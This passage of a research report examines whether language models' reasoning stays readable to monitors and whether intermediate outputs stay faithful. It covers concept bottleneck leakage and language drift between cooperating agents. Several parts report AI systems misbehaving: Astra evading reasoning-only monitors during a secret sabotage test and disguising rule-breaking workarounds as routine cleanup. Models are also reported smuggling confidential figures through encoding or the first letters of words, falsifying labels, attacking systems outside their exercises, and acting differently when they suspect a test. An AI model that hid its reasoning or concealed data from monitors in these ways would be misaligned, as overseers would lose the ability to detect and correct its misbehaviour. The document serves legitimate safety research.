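- Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A grader that saw it agreed with graders that did not about as often as those graders agreed with one another when their prompts differed slightly.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so that model lacks a comparable control.

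Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern about deploying the models that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. Before seeing it, the reviewer had thought it plausible that access to the reasoning had a huge effect, and an effect of that size would have shown up in OpenAI's measurements.

The remaining concern is mostly about small effects on rare statements. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3 per cent that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning things like a misaligned goal of gaining power. Even then, a model's reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something damaging. But developers would have lost an early sign of the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might also omit such statements.

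### How a rare disclosure could disappear

Redwood Research illustrates the concern with a hypothetical case. The affected graders scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose that in 0.1 per cent of those attempts the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in its reasoning, and that the grader lowered the reward in those cases and no others. The share of all attempts in which the model lost reward for the mention is then:

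1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 attempts in every million

(Redwood's post gives 150 per million, which fits the 1 per cent used in one of its footnotes.) During training, the model might learn to keep the goal but leave it out of its reasoning.

Neither of OpenAI's arguments rules this out. Graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree with each other on 3 per cent of attempts just because their prompts differ, so a comparison between graders could easily miss an extra disagreement on 0.1 per cent. The monitorability score might not change either, because a model could stop mentioning its goals while still mentioning the hints in test questions just as often.

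Someone who read enough of the original transcripts would notice. A reader of 1,000 affected attempts would find one mention on average, with about a 37 per cent chance of finding none. The reviewer thinks it plausible that OpenAI's staff, or models searching for anomalies, had read enough to rule out this case. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the case unlikely but could not share their reasons.

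Such weak pressure could still matter, because the other attempts don't necessarily reward the model for mentioning the goal, so small changes in one direction can add up over a long training run. The reviewer assumes that they add up roughly in proportion. Under this assumption, if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth as much variation in reward as everything else together, a million attempts would change the reasoning about as much as 100 attempts graded on the reasoning alone. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption but doesn't establish it.

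### What counts as a small amount of training

If the assumption is right, the total amount of training matters as much as the percentage affected. OpenAI does not publish the total, but Redwood Research suggests it might have been ten trillion tokens. The hypothetical penalties would then cover 150 million tokens at a disclosure rate of 0.1 per cent, or 1.5 billion at 1 per cent. The reviewer thinks even this small fraction could exceed the amount of training in almost all published research on how quickly reasoning loses its value to a monitor.

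Reflection, which makes its models' parameters public, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it trained Beam on more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. If the OpenAI case had occurred in a run of that size, graders would have seen the reasoning in 1.5 million attempts and penalised the mention in 1,500. The spillover experiments changed Qwen3-4B's reasoning within 10,000 attempts, so 1,500 penalties are not obviously too few to matter. However, the penalties in those experiments applied to behaviour that occurred constantly, and nobody has shown that 1,500 would be enough in a model much larger than Qwen3-4B.

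OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning in several experimental training runs and looked for changes in properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more samples affected by such grading than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, but expects different properties to change at different speeds. It suggests repeating the experiments with rarer properties, such as occasional mentions of misaligned tendencies.

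How reassuring all this is also depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found the conclusion very reasonable if the undisclosed facts support it, but somewhat weaker based on the published evidence alone. If OpenAI had selected its results to reassure people, the reviewer would not find that evidence convincing at all.

### A false alarm in the monitorability score

A monitorability score can also change when the reasoning has not. Guan and colleagues reported that scores on a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose) appeared to fall during the training of one of OpenAI's most advanced models. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they later traced the fall to random variation.

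The test compares 30 answers to each question under normal conditions with 30 given after a prompt that encourages a wrong answer. The researchers had kept every question on which wrong answers became more common, because a monitor should find sandbagging in those cases. But if the model answers a question wrongly 20 per cent of the time whatever the prompt, chance alone will make wrong answers appear about 10 percentage points more common roughly one time in six with samples this small. Late in training, the model rarely sandbagged, so many of the remaining questions had been kept by chance, and the monitor got a low score because it didn't find sandbagging that had not happened.

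Guan and colleagues now split the answers at random, using 60 per cent to decide whether the prompt clearly affected a question and the rest to calculate the score, so that a fluke in the first group does not inflate the score. After this correction, fewer than 10 per cent of the questions qualified from about training step 600 onwards, and the researchers consider the later scores too unreliable to report. This removes the apparent decline, but it also leaves no measurement of monitorability for the last part of training.

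They also state that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct optimization pressure on reasoning and will publish monitorability results with new reasoning models as long as such monitoring remains important to its safety strategy.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company announced GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there.

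OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. A monitor that saw everything, including actions, also scored lower at most lengths, while one that saw only the actions scored higher. OpenAI attributes most of the loss to Astra's shorter reasoning, which is more often empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length.

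Length does not explain everything. On one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the opinion. On coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol was more open about getting around the rule. OpenAI finds the wording consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but does not regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

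The higher scores for monitors that saw only actions are also less reassuring than they look. On one task, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them badly. It usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while Sol used subtler methods, such as hiding them in the first letters of words or lines.

Astra also needs written reasoning for fewer kinds of task than earlier models did, which is the risk described in the theory. When OpenAI prevented it from writing out its reasoning, it completed many more kinds of task than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

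### Control over the reasoning

OpenAI's earlier finding that models could rarely follow instructions about the form of their reasoning is also less reassuring given Astra's results. OpenAI found that Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of pieces of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI gives two examples that suggest where this control may end. In the first, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, but the question mainly requires recall. In the second, Astra was given a physics problem and told to alternate capital and small letters. It did so, but it still wrote out its calculation, which remained readable. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra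 can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

In another test, OpenAI asked the models to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's systems while doing ordinary coding work. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that were given only the reasoning, especially when it had step-by-step instructions. A sensitive monitor built for the test, which was also given the actions, caught nearly every successful attempt. But the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses did worse, and sometimes didn't give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert the security team.

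The cause is unclear. Unlike with earlier models, Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it applied no significant direct grading pressure to the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the increase in control. Greater depth could still have reduced monitorability in other ways, as Sheffield and colleagues suggested. Training on results may have made Astra's reasoning less informative without anyone grading the text, but OpenAI has not trained a comparable model with less reinforcement learning to test this.

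OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak as "deeply worried" by the trend because such monitoring "has no good substitute now".

### Fewer alarms from a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released Astra partly because it judged that the model behaves better than Sol. For one comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model redo the last turn, and ran a monitor on the results. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

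Alarms might fall for a less monitorable model only because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. To explain the whole difference, the monitor's catch rate for Astra's serious misbehaviour would have to be less than half its rate for Sol's. A gap that large seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data or disabling a monitoring system, which are visible whatever the model writes in its reasoning. It is more plausible for subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor research, where OpenAI expects actions alone to be inconclusive.

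The models may also behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI found signs of suspicion in Astra's reasoning in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When it left out every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. But this only excludes tasks in which a model wrote its suspicion down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining internal activity showed signs of unwritten suspicion in about 29 per cent of Mythos Preview's behavioural test transcripts.

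### Reading motives in the reasoning

Developers also use chains of thought to work out why a model misbehaved, which is harder than detecting that it did. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises and found that it sometimes attacked systems outside the exercise. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that everything was simulated, its attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute could not tell how much this belief influenced Astra's actions.

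Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it worked to upload a malicious package to a real public software repository, despite clear evidence in its environment that the internet connection was real. The model may have misread the evidence, or it may have used the claim as a convenient reason to carry on. We can't tell which from the written claim alone. A better test would be to vary how real the environment seems and check whether the behaviour changes.

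OpenAI measures how often Astra adjusts its behaviour because it thinks someone is grading or watching it. Another model reads Astra's reasoning and decides whether such a thought seems to have led to the action. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in this method, since the judgment depends on interpreting the text and does not establish a cause.

Outsiders can check only some of this work. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. In one exercise, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at one of the highest reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning expressed suspicion of a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo had no access to Sol's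 reasoning, so it compared this figure with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. The main evidence that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's therefore comes from OpenAI, which had little commercial reason to exaggerate the decline.

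## Modular networks whose intermediate outputs could be checked

Nobody can say exactly what a language model's reasoning should contain, so researchers have had to test it with planted hints, known hacks and monitors' alarms. Two older kinds of system allow a more direct check because their designers gave each intermediate output a fixed meaning, such as "these are the dogs in the picture" or "this bird has black wings", which anyone could compare with the truth.

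### Splitting a question into modules

A neural module network turns a question into a small program and runs each step on a separate trained part, called a module. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, it would:

1. run a "find" module that picks out the dogs
2. run a "filter" module that keeps only the black ones
3. count both sets
4. answer "true" if the two counts match.

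Every step produces a result that a person can inspect. A separate detector draws boxes around possible objects, and "find" gives each box a probability of containing a dog.

But the modules may not do what their names suggest. Developers usually train them together on the final answer, so training rewards equally any division of labour that produces the right answer. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, show a network that correctly answered "false" to the sentence about dogs although its "find" module had missed one of them, because the module was filtering as well as finding. Someone reading the steps would think the network had simply overlooked a dog.

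### How far the modules strayed

Subramanian and colleagues measured this problem on two datasets. In NLVR2, a network decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. Annotators marked what each module should have picked out in 536 examples. The researchers gave the modules an F1 score, which is 1 if they pick all the right boxes and no others, and 0 if they pick none of the right ones. The networks received correct programs, so parsing errors could not explain a low score. The highest possible average was 0.89 because the detector's boxes did not always match the annotators'.

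| Network | Accuracy | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simple adding counter | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network with the flexible counter was almost as accurate as one without modules, but its intermediate results were nearly meaningless. In one example, the "find" module gave senseless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter still produced the correct answer of three.

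The flexible counter could do this because it received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities. It could identify the objects itself, so training put little pressure on "find" and "filter" to work as intended. The simple counter only adds up the probabilities, so its count can be right only if the outputs of the earlier modules are. But it counts overlapping boxes twice, and it treats 20 boxes with a 5 per cent probability each as one object. The restricted counter learns to correct both problems with fewer than 300 parameters, and it doesn't receive the visual features.

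The other two changes also limited what a module could do or trained it more directly for its task. Language models represent each word in the context of the whole sentence, so in the phrase "red car", the representation of "car" may already include the redness. A "find" module that receives this representation can then look for red cars, which makes the "filter" module redundant. One change prevented this by hiding the other words from the module. For the other change, the researchers first trained "find" and "filter" on a different dataset that had correct boxes for both.

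Together, these changes raised the module score from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. However, the modules still reached only about half the highest possible score. They did much better on common objects, with an average score of 0.71 when the program had to find dogs, compared with 0.05 for safety pins.

### The same test on text

In DROP, the network answers questions about a passage, such as one about the longest touchdown in a football report. Each module spreads its probability over the words of the passage. The researchers marked the correct phrases for 215 questions and scored each module by adding up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave them, so lower scores are better. If a module should pick out three phrases, it does best by giving each a third of the probability, which scores 3.3. Giving each about 11 per cent would score about 6.5,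 and giving each 2.4 per cent about 11.2.

A network that had learned from example programs but had no supervision of its module outputs scored 11.2, where lower is better. Adding supervision for the modules that find numbers and dates improved this to 6.5 and slightly raised the score for final answers, from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100. Modules without direct supervision also improved, including the general "find" module, which went from 13.7 to 7.6.

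One module could skip the program and pull an answer straight from the passage. Removing it improved the module score, where lower is better, from 9.5 to 6.9, but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. The shortcut had helped with questions the other modules couldn't handle, but those modules learned nothing whenever the network used it.

Subramanian and colleagues also argue that removing the modules for sorting and comparing makes the remaining modules less faithful, because "find" then has to pick the longest touchdown by itself. Their evidence is less clear here, because the network without those modules scored 8.4, worse than the supervised network's 6.5 but better than the unsupervised network's 11.2.

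Faithful modules did not always help a network handle new kinds of questions. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best on programs unlike those in its training. On DROP, supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the training questions were about maximums and the test questions were about minimums. Developers who care only about final results will therefore sometimes, but not always, have a reason to keep intermediate outputs accurate.

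### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor uses the input to estimate the value of each concept on a fixed list, and a label predictor then computes the final answer from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used this design to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird from 112 features, such as wing colour. A radiologist who disagrees with the estimate for bone spurs can correct it and see how the grade changes.

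They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, the concept predictor learns from inputs with known concepts, and the label predictor learns from the true concepts. The two parts meet only when the finished model is in use.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns in the same way and is then frozen. The label predictor learns from its estimates, including its mistakes.
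- In joint training, both parts learn at once. The model minimises its label error plus its concept error multiplied by a weight, λ. A small λ makes accurate concepts less important.

| Training | Error in X-ray grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

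The X-ray errors are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3. For X-rays, all three methods matched or slightly beat an ordinary network. For birds, using concepts lowered accuracy, but joint training recovered most of the loss and got slightly more of the concepts right. Someone who looked only at these figures would choose joint training.

### A correct concept that reveals the class

Joint training has a less visible cost, which researchers call leakage. It occurs when a concept estimate carries information about the final label beyond what the true concept carries. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as:

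I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the true concepts and ĉ the estimated ones. H is the uncertainty that remains about the label, so leakage is the mutual information between the label and the estimated concepts, given the true concepts.

Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common species of bird, A and B, which both have black wings. Its only concept is "has black wings", which it scores at 0.9 for every bird of species A and 0.8 for every bird of species B. Any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, so the model gets the concept right every time. But a label predictor that answers "A" whenever the score is above 0.85 also gets the species right every time.

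The true concept is the same for all the birds, so it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. The score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the model passed on a plain "yes" instead of the score, the leakage would be zero and the label predictor would do no better than chance.

Suppose a birdwatcher sees a score of 0.8 for a bird whose wings are plainly black and corrects it to 1. The label predictor changes its answer from B to A, which is wrong. If the birdwatcher corrects every score this way, accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent, although every correction is true. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this on the X-rays, where replacing the estimated concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error of a joint model with a very small λ. In most of their models, however, correcting just two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

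The same example shows why joint training encourages leakage. A standard penalty for a concept that is present is the negative natural logarithm of its score. If both species score 0.9, the average penalty is 0.105. Lowering species B to 0.8 raises the average by 0.059, to 0.164. But the label penalty can then fall from 0.693, its value when the model guesses between two species, to almost zero. The change lowers the total penalty unless λ is above about 12. With scores of 0.99 and 0.98, it would lower the total even with a λ of 130, so a heavier weight on the concepts may only lead the model to use smaller differences.

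### Leakage without joint training

Sequential training removes this incentive because the concept predictor gets no feedback from the label predictor, but leakage can still occur. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even from two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They had removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. Without leakage, the label predictor should have been right half the time, but it reached 69 per cent.

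The scores were informative because a concept predictor gives a higher score to an image closer to its boundary between yes and no. For instance, a nine may look more like a four than a zero does. The scores therefore preserve some of the layout of the images, which the label predictor learned to use. In the bird example, species A might score higher simply because its wings are a deeper black.

Independent training uses the same concept predictor as sequential training, so the scores contain just as much leaked information by the definition above. But the label predictor learned only from true concepts, so it hasn't learned to exploit that information, which makes corrections safer. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten X-ray concepts with their true values, the independently trained model made smaller errors than the sequentially and jointly trained ones.

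Leakage can become severe when a jointly trained model lacks a concept it needs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on whether at least two of three unrelated conditions were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two conditions determine the label when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise the model can only guess, so knowing them alone allows at most 75 per cent accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent. Both concept scores still closely tracked their own conditions, but each also helped predict the missing one. Adding a spare, unlabelled slot did not solve the problem, because the model did not reliably represent the missing condition there.

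According to *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), joint models leak more because the label predictor can shape the concept scores, but the size of the effect varies. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), agents in a cooking game learned to act through concepts, and joint training earned about as much reward as sequential training. Performance fell only very slightly when the experimenters intervened on the concepts, which suggests that little had leaked.

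### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

Leakage may not show up in accuracy figures at all. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of jointly trained models with nearly identical accuracy. They replaced all the estimated concepts with the true ones and measured how far accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. Some models used probabilities as scores, while others used logits, the raw numbers that a network normally converts to values between 0 and 1.

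| Dataset | Model | Concepts correct | Labels correct | Accuracy lost after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Synthetic table | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Simple flat shapes | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Simple flat shapes | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
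| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

Both models in the last pair got every concept and every label right, to the precision reported, yet one lost two-thirds of its accuracy when it received the true concepts. An evaluator who checked that a plan's individual statements were true could be misled in the same way.

Parisini and colleagues warn that the correction test, too, can miss leakage, although a large fall in accuracy is a clear sign of it. They therefore also score leakage by comparing how well each estimated concept predicts the label with how well the true concept does. This score was higher in models that handled corrections badly, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84 across eight datasets. A larger λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. When λ exceeded about 10, the models often learned their main task poorly, or leakage rose again.

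Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and the other from the true and estimated concepts together. If the second classifier predicts better, the estimated concepts must contain information about the label that the true concepts lack. They tested this mainly on synthetic data where they controlled how much information leaked. The leakage estimates followed the planted amount in nearly every set-up, although a few were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information. Both methods require knowing the true concepts.

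### Soft scores and hard answers

The obvious remedy is to round each soft score to a hard yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) tested this on artificial data much like the black-winged birds example, with a concept that was easy to learn but useless for predicting the label. Rounding cut label accuracy from 85.6 per cent to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

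Rounding also removes information that a reader may want. A score of 0.55 can reflect real doubt, and in one of their other datasets, doubt about the concept was the best clue to the label. Accuracy there was 99.7 per cent with soft scores and 51.9 per cent with hard ones. Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of the difference by running the concept predictor repeatedly with random parts switched off, rounding each result and averaging the votes. With this method, accuracy was 95.2 per cent on that dataset and stayed at 49.7 per cent on the one where the concept was useless.

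Hard answers can also leak information, because their mistakes can be informative. Suppose species A and B both have black wings, but a model wrongly answers "no" for a tenth of the birds of species B and never for those of species A. Every "no" would then identify a bird of species B. Parisini and colleagues nonetheless treat hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by definition, and their leakage measurements for these models were close to zero.

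A long list of hard answers can also reveal more than its designers intended, even if each answer is correct. Mahinpei and colleagues sorted images of digits by up to 100 random, meaningless rules, then used the results to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Accuracy was 55.8 per cent with one hard answer and 78.3 per cent with 100. The corresponding figures for soft scores were 59.2 and 92.4 per cent. The definition of leakage measures only what the estimates add to the truth, so it misses this information when all the hard answers are correct.

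### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers in this field treat it as a defect to remove. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will make avoidable mistakes. For example, a model that identifies reptiles needs information about scales even if the list omits them.

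Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the listed concepts leave out and stays separate from the part of the model that people change when they correct a concept. The proposed training method also penalizes wrong labels predicted after the true concepts replace the estimated ones. This trains the label predictor to respond sensibly to corrections while using the extra information for everything else.

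In the main demonstration, a bird model had 22 of the usual 112 concepts and 500 extra numbers with no assigned meaning. It identified 73.3 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model with the same concepts and no extra numbers. Its concept estimates were about as good, and correcting them improved its accuracy further. The two models also relied on much the same concepts, sharing on average 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5, while a model with extra numbers but no added penalty shared only 2.0 with the independently trained model.

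These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they answer less convincingly the objection that leakage makes the intermediate output a worse explanation. Parisini and colleagues had made that objection the year before with a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy and displays the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the model doesn't display, so it may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade. A doctor then can't tell what the recommendation is based on, and correcting the grade may also change the hidden information about spread.

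Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users of a leaky model can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that this happens with any model whose concepts are incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But a hard, independently trained model with 22 concepts, though often wrong, bases its answer only on those 22 visible values, whereas the leaky model gets its additional 26 percentage points of accuracy from numbers that nobody can read. Similar top-five lists don't rule out a large combined effect from hundreds of smaller weights.

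Whether to accept leakage depends on what the intermediate output is for. Someone who wants accurate bird identification and the ability to correct it should probably accept benign leakage, but someone who reads the concepts to find out whether a decision has a dangerous basis needs to know that nothing important has bypassed the concepts. If leakage is unavoidable, keeping it in a separate, labelled channel at least lets reviewers switch that channel off and see which decisions change. Espinosa Zarlenga also does not resolve the safety concern that leaked information may help a model learn shortcuts that fail in new conditions.

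### What this means for training a planner and an executor

When one score trains both the component that writes an intermediate output and the component that uses it, the first learns to produce whatever helps the second, whether or not it fits the output's stated meaning. The delivery planner's choice between "resolve" and "clear" outstanding orders is a private code that works like the choice between 0.9 and 0.8.

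Independent training suggests a safer arrangement, in which developers train the planner without feedback from the executor's results and train the executor on plans whose meaning people have already confirmed. The executor would then have no chance to learn quirks in the planner's wording. The bird experiments suggest that this would reduce accuracy somewhat, though the X-ray experiments suggest that the loss can be small. The flexible counter suggests that an executor may not need the plan at all if it can see everything the planner saw and is capable enough to do the planner's job. Its good results would then be little evidence that the plan was accurate.

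This evidence comes from systems much smaller than current language models. Some of the concept predictors had a single hidden layer of 128 units. The concepts were few and fixed in advance, and every training example had labels giving their correct values. A written plan has no such labels, and its wording can carry far more hidden information than a score between 0 and 1. Rounding has no obvious equivalent for English sentences, although a form with fixed options might come close.

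These networks also could not act strategically. They had no information that people would read their concepts, and nobody penalised them for what the concepts revealed. The leakage arose because it reduced training error. The experiments therefore don't measure how much worse the problem would become if a planner also gained from misleading its reviewers.

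## Teams of language models that pass plans and criticism to one another

Language models in a team send each other sentences that have an ordinary English meaning before any training starts. Training the whole team on its joint result can weaken that meaning, and some recent designs drop the sentences altogether.

### Messages with no fixed meaning

In early experiments, agents had no language to start from. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set cooperative puzzles in which each agent saw only part of the situation and could send the others simple signals. Nobody gave the signals a meaning, so the agents had to develop a code. The researchers tried two ways of learning one:

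- An agent could choose a signal as it would any other action and learn from the team's reward. This makes learning hard, because a useful signal earns nothing until the receiver has learned to act on it.
- In differentiable communication, agents exchanged real numbers during training. The receiver's error then passed back through the message as a gradient, which told the sender how to adjust each number to reduce that error. After training, the agents had to round each number to 0 or 1.

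A gradient carries much more information than a reward, so differentiable communication can fit the sender and receiver more closely to each other. Joint training of concept models had a similar effect and encouraged leakage. Neither method favours a code that people can understand. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) expect that decoding such messages may amount to finding patterns in them or grouping those with similar internal representations.

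### English that drifts from its meaning

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) found in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* that even agents pretrained to write natural language could move far away from it when they were rewarded only for success at a task.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) measured language drift in a translation game. One agent translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. The researchers scored each language by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training the agents together raised the German score by 11.32 points, from 15.7, but lowered the English score by 10.2 points. The English became a worse translation of the French, so anyone checking it would have had a poorer idea of the German that followed.

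Drift can affect the form of a message or its meaning. Lee and colleagues used a language model to keep the sentences looking like English, and tied the words to images to preserve their meaning. The agents communicated best with both constraints. The language model constraint would do little for plan review, since "resolve outstanding orders" is good English whatever the executor does in response. In the translation game, limiting the length of the English also limited the drift. Seeded iterated learning, a different training schedule, countered drift while the agents still learned the task.

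Among the early experiments, the one in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) most closely resembles a planner and executor. An instructor wrote subgoals in English, and an executor turned them into moves in a complex strategy game. Training on many tasks at once reduced semantic drift in this game, and the agents also learned from fewer attempts. The paper proves that such training eliminates drift in a well-studied family of simple signalling games. A made-up example illustrates why this might work. A planner and executor that handle only late deliveries can use "resolve" to mean "cancel" without hurting their performance, but this would cause errors if the same executor also had to resolve billing disputes.

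Current language models have learned from far more human writing than these agents had, which should slow any drift, but none of these experiments measures by how much.

### Plans passed as internal states

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate*, built a team that passes on no written plan at all. One pretrained model plays a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver in turn:

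1. The planner, critic and refiner each receive the question and instructions for their role. Each adds a block of internal values to a shared record. These values come from the key-value cache, the store that lets a transformer refer back to text it has already processed.
2. The solver reads the shared record and the question, then writes its reasoning and answer in ordinary text.
3. Training compares only the solver's text with a correct solution and adjusts a small set of added parameters.

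The paper describes gradients passing back through every role, but its diagram shows updates only to the solver. The discrepancy matters for drift because a planner with fixed parameters can't adapt its messages to the solver.

The main results compare this trained team with an untrained model and an untrained team that communicates in text. A fairer comparison also includes a text team whose model was trained on the same examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B on two mathematics competitions (AIME), difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and elementary science questions (OpenBookQA).

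| Test | Single model | Text team | Text team, fine-tuned | Team sharing internal states, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.9 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 83.6 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 85.8 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for the whole gain on AIME 2024. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the 6.7-point advantage on AIME 2025 amounts to two problems. The advantages on the science tests rest on more questions, about 13 out of 198 and 46 out of 1,000. The fine-tuned text team learned from single-agent examples and not as a team, so these results can't show how well a jointly trained text team would do.

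The solver may not have needed much of what the other roles passed on. When Yu and colleagues replaced the planner's and critic's values with zeros during training, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7 to 70.0 per cent, again a difference of two problems. Replacing the refiner's values with zeros had the same effect. Accuracy was 50 per cent with no internal steps from any role, so the shared record did help. But the small loss without the planner's and critic's values resembles the result from the modular network, where the counter could find the objects without the other modules.

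People reading this team's output can see the solver's reasoning, but not the plan or criticism behind it. In one failure of an earlier, untrained version, the question was about rectangular boxes, but the solver started discussing a tetrahedron and ended in gibberish. If the models had exchanged written messages, a developer could have checked which role introduced the tetrahedron. Sharing internal states also increases the team's opaque serial depth.

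### A message without words

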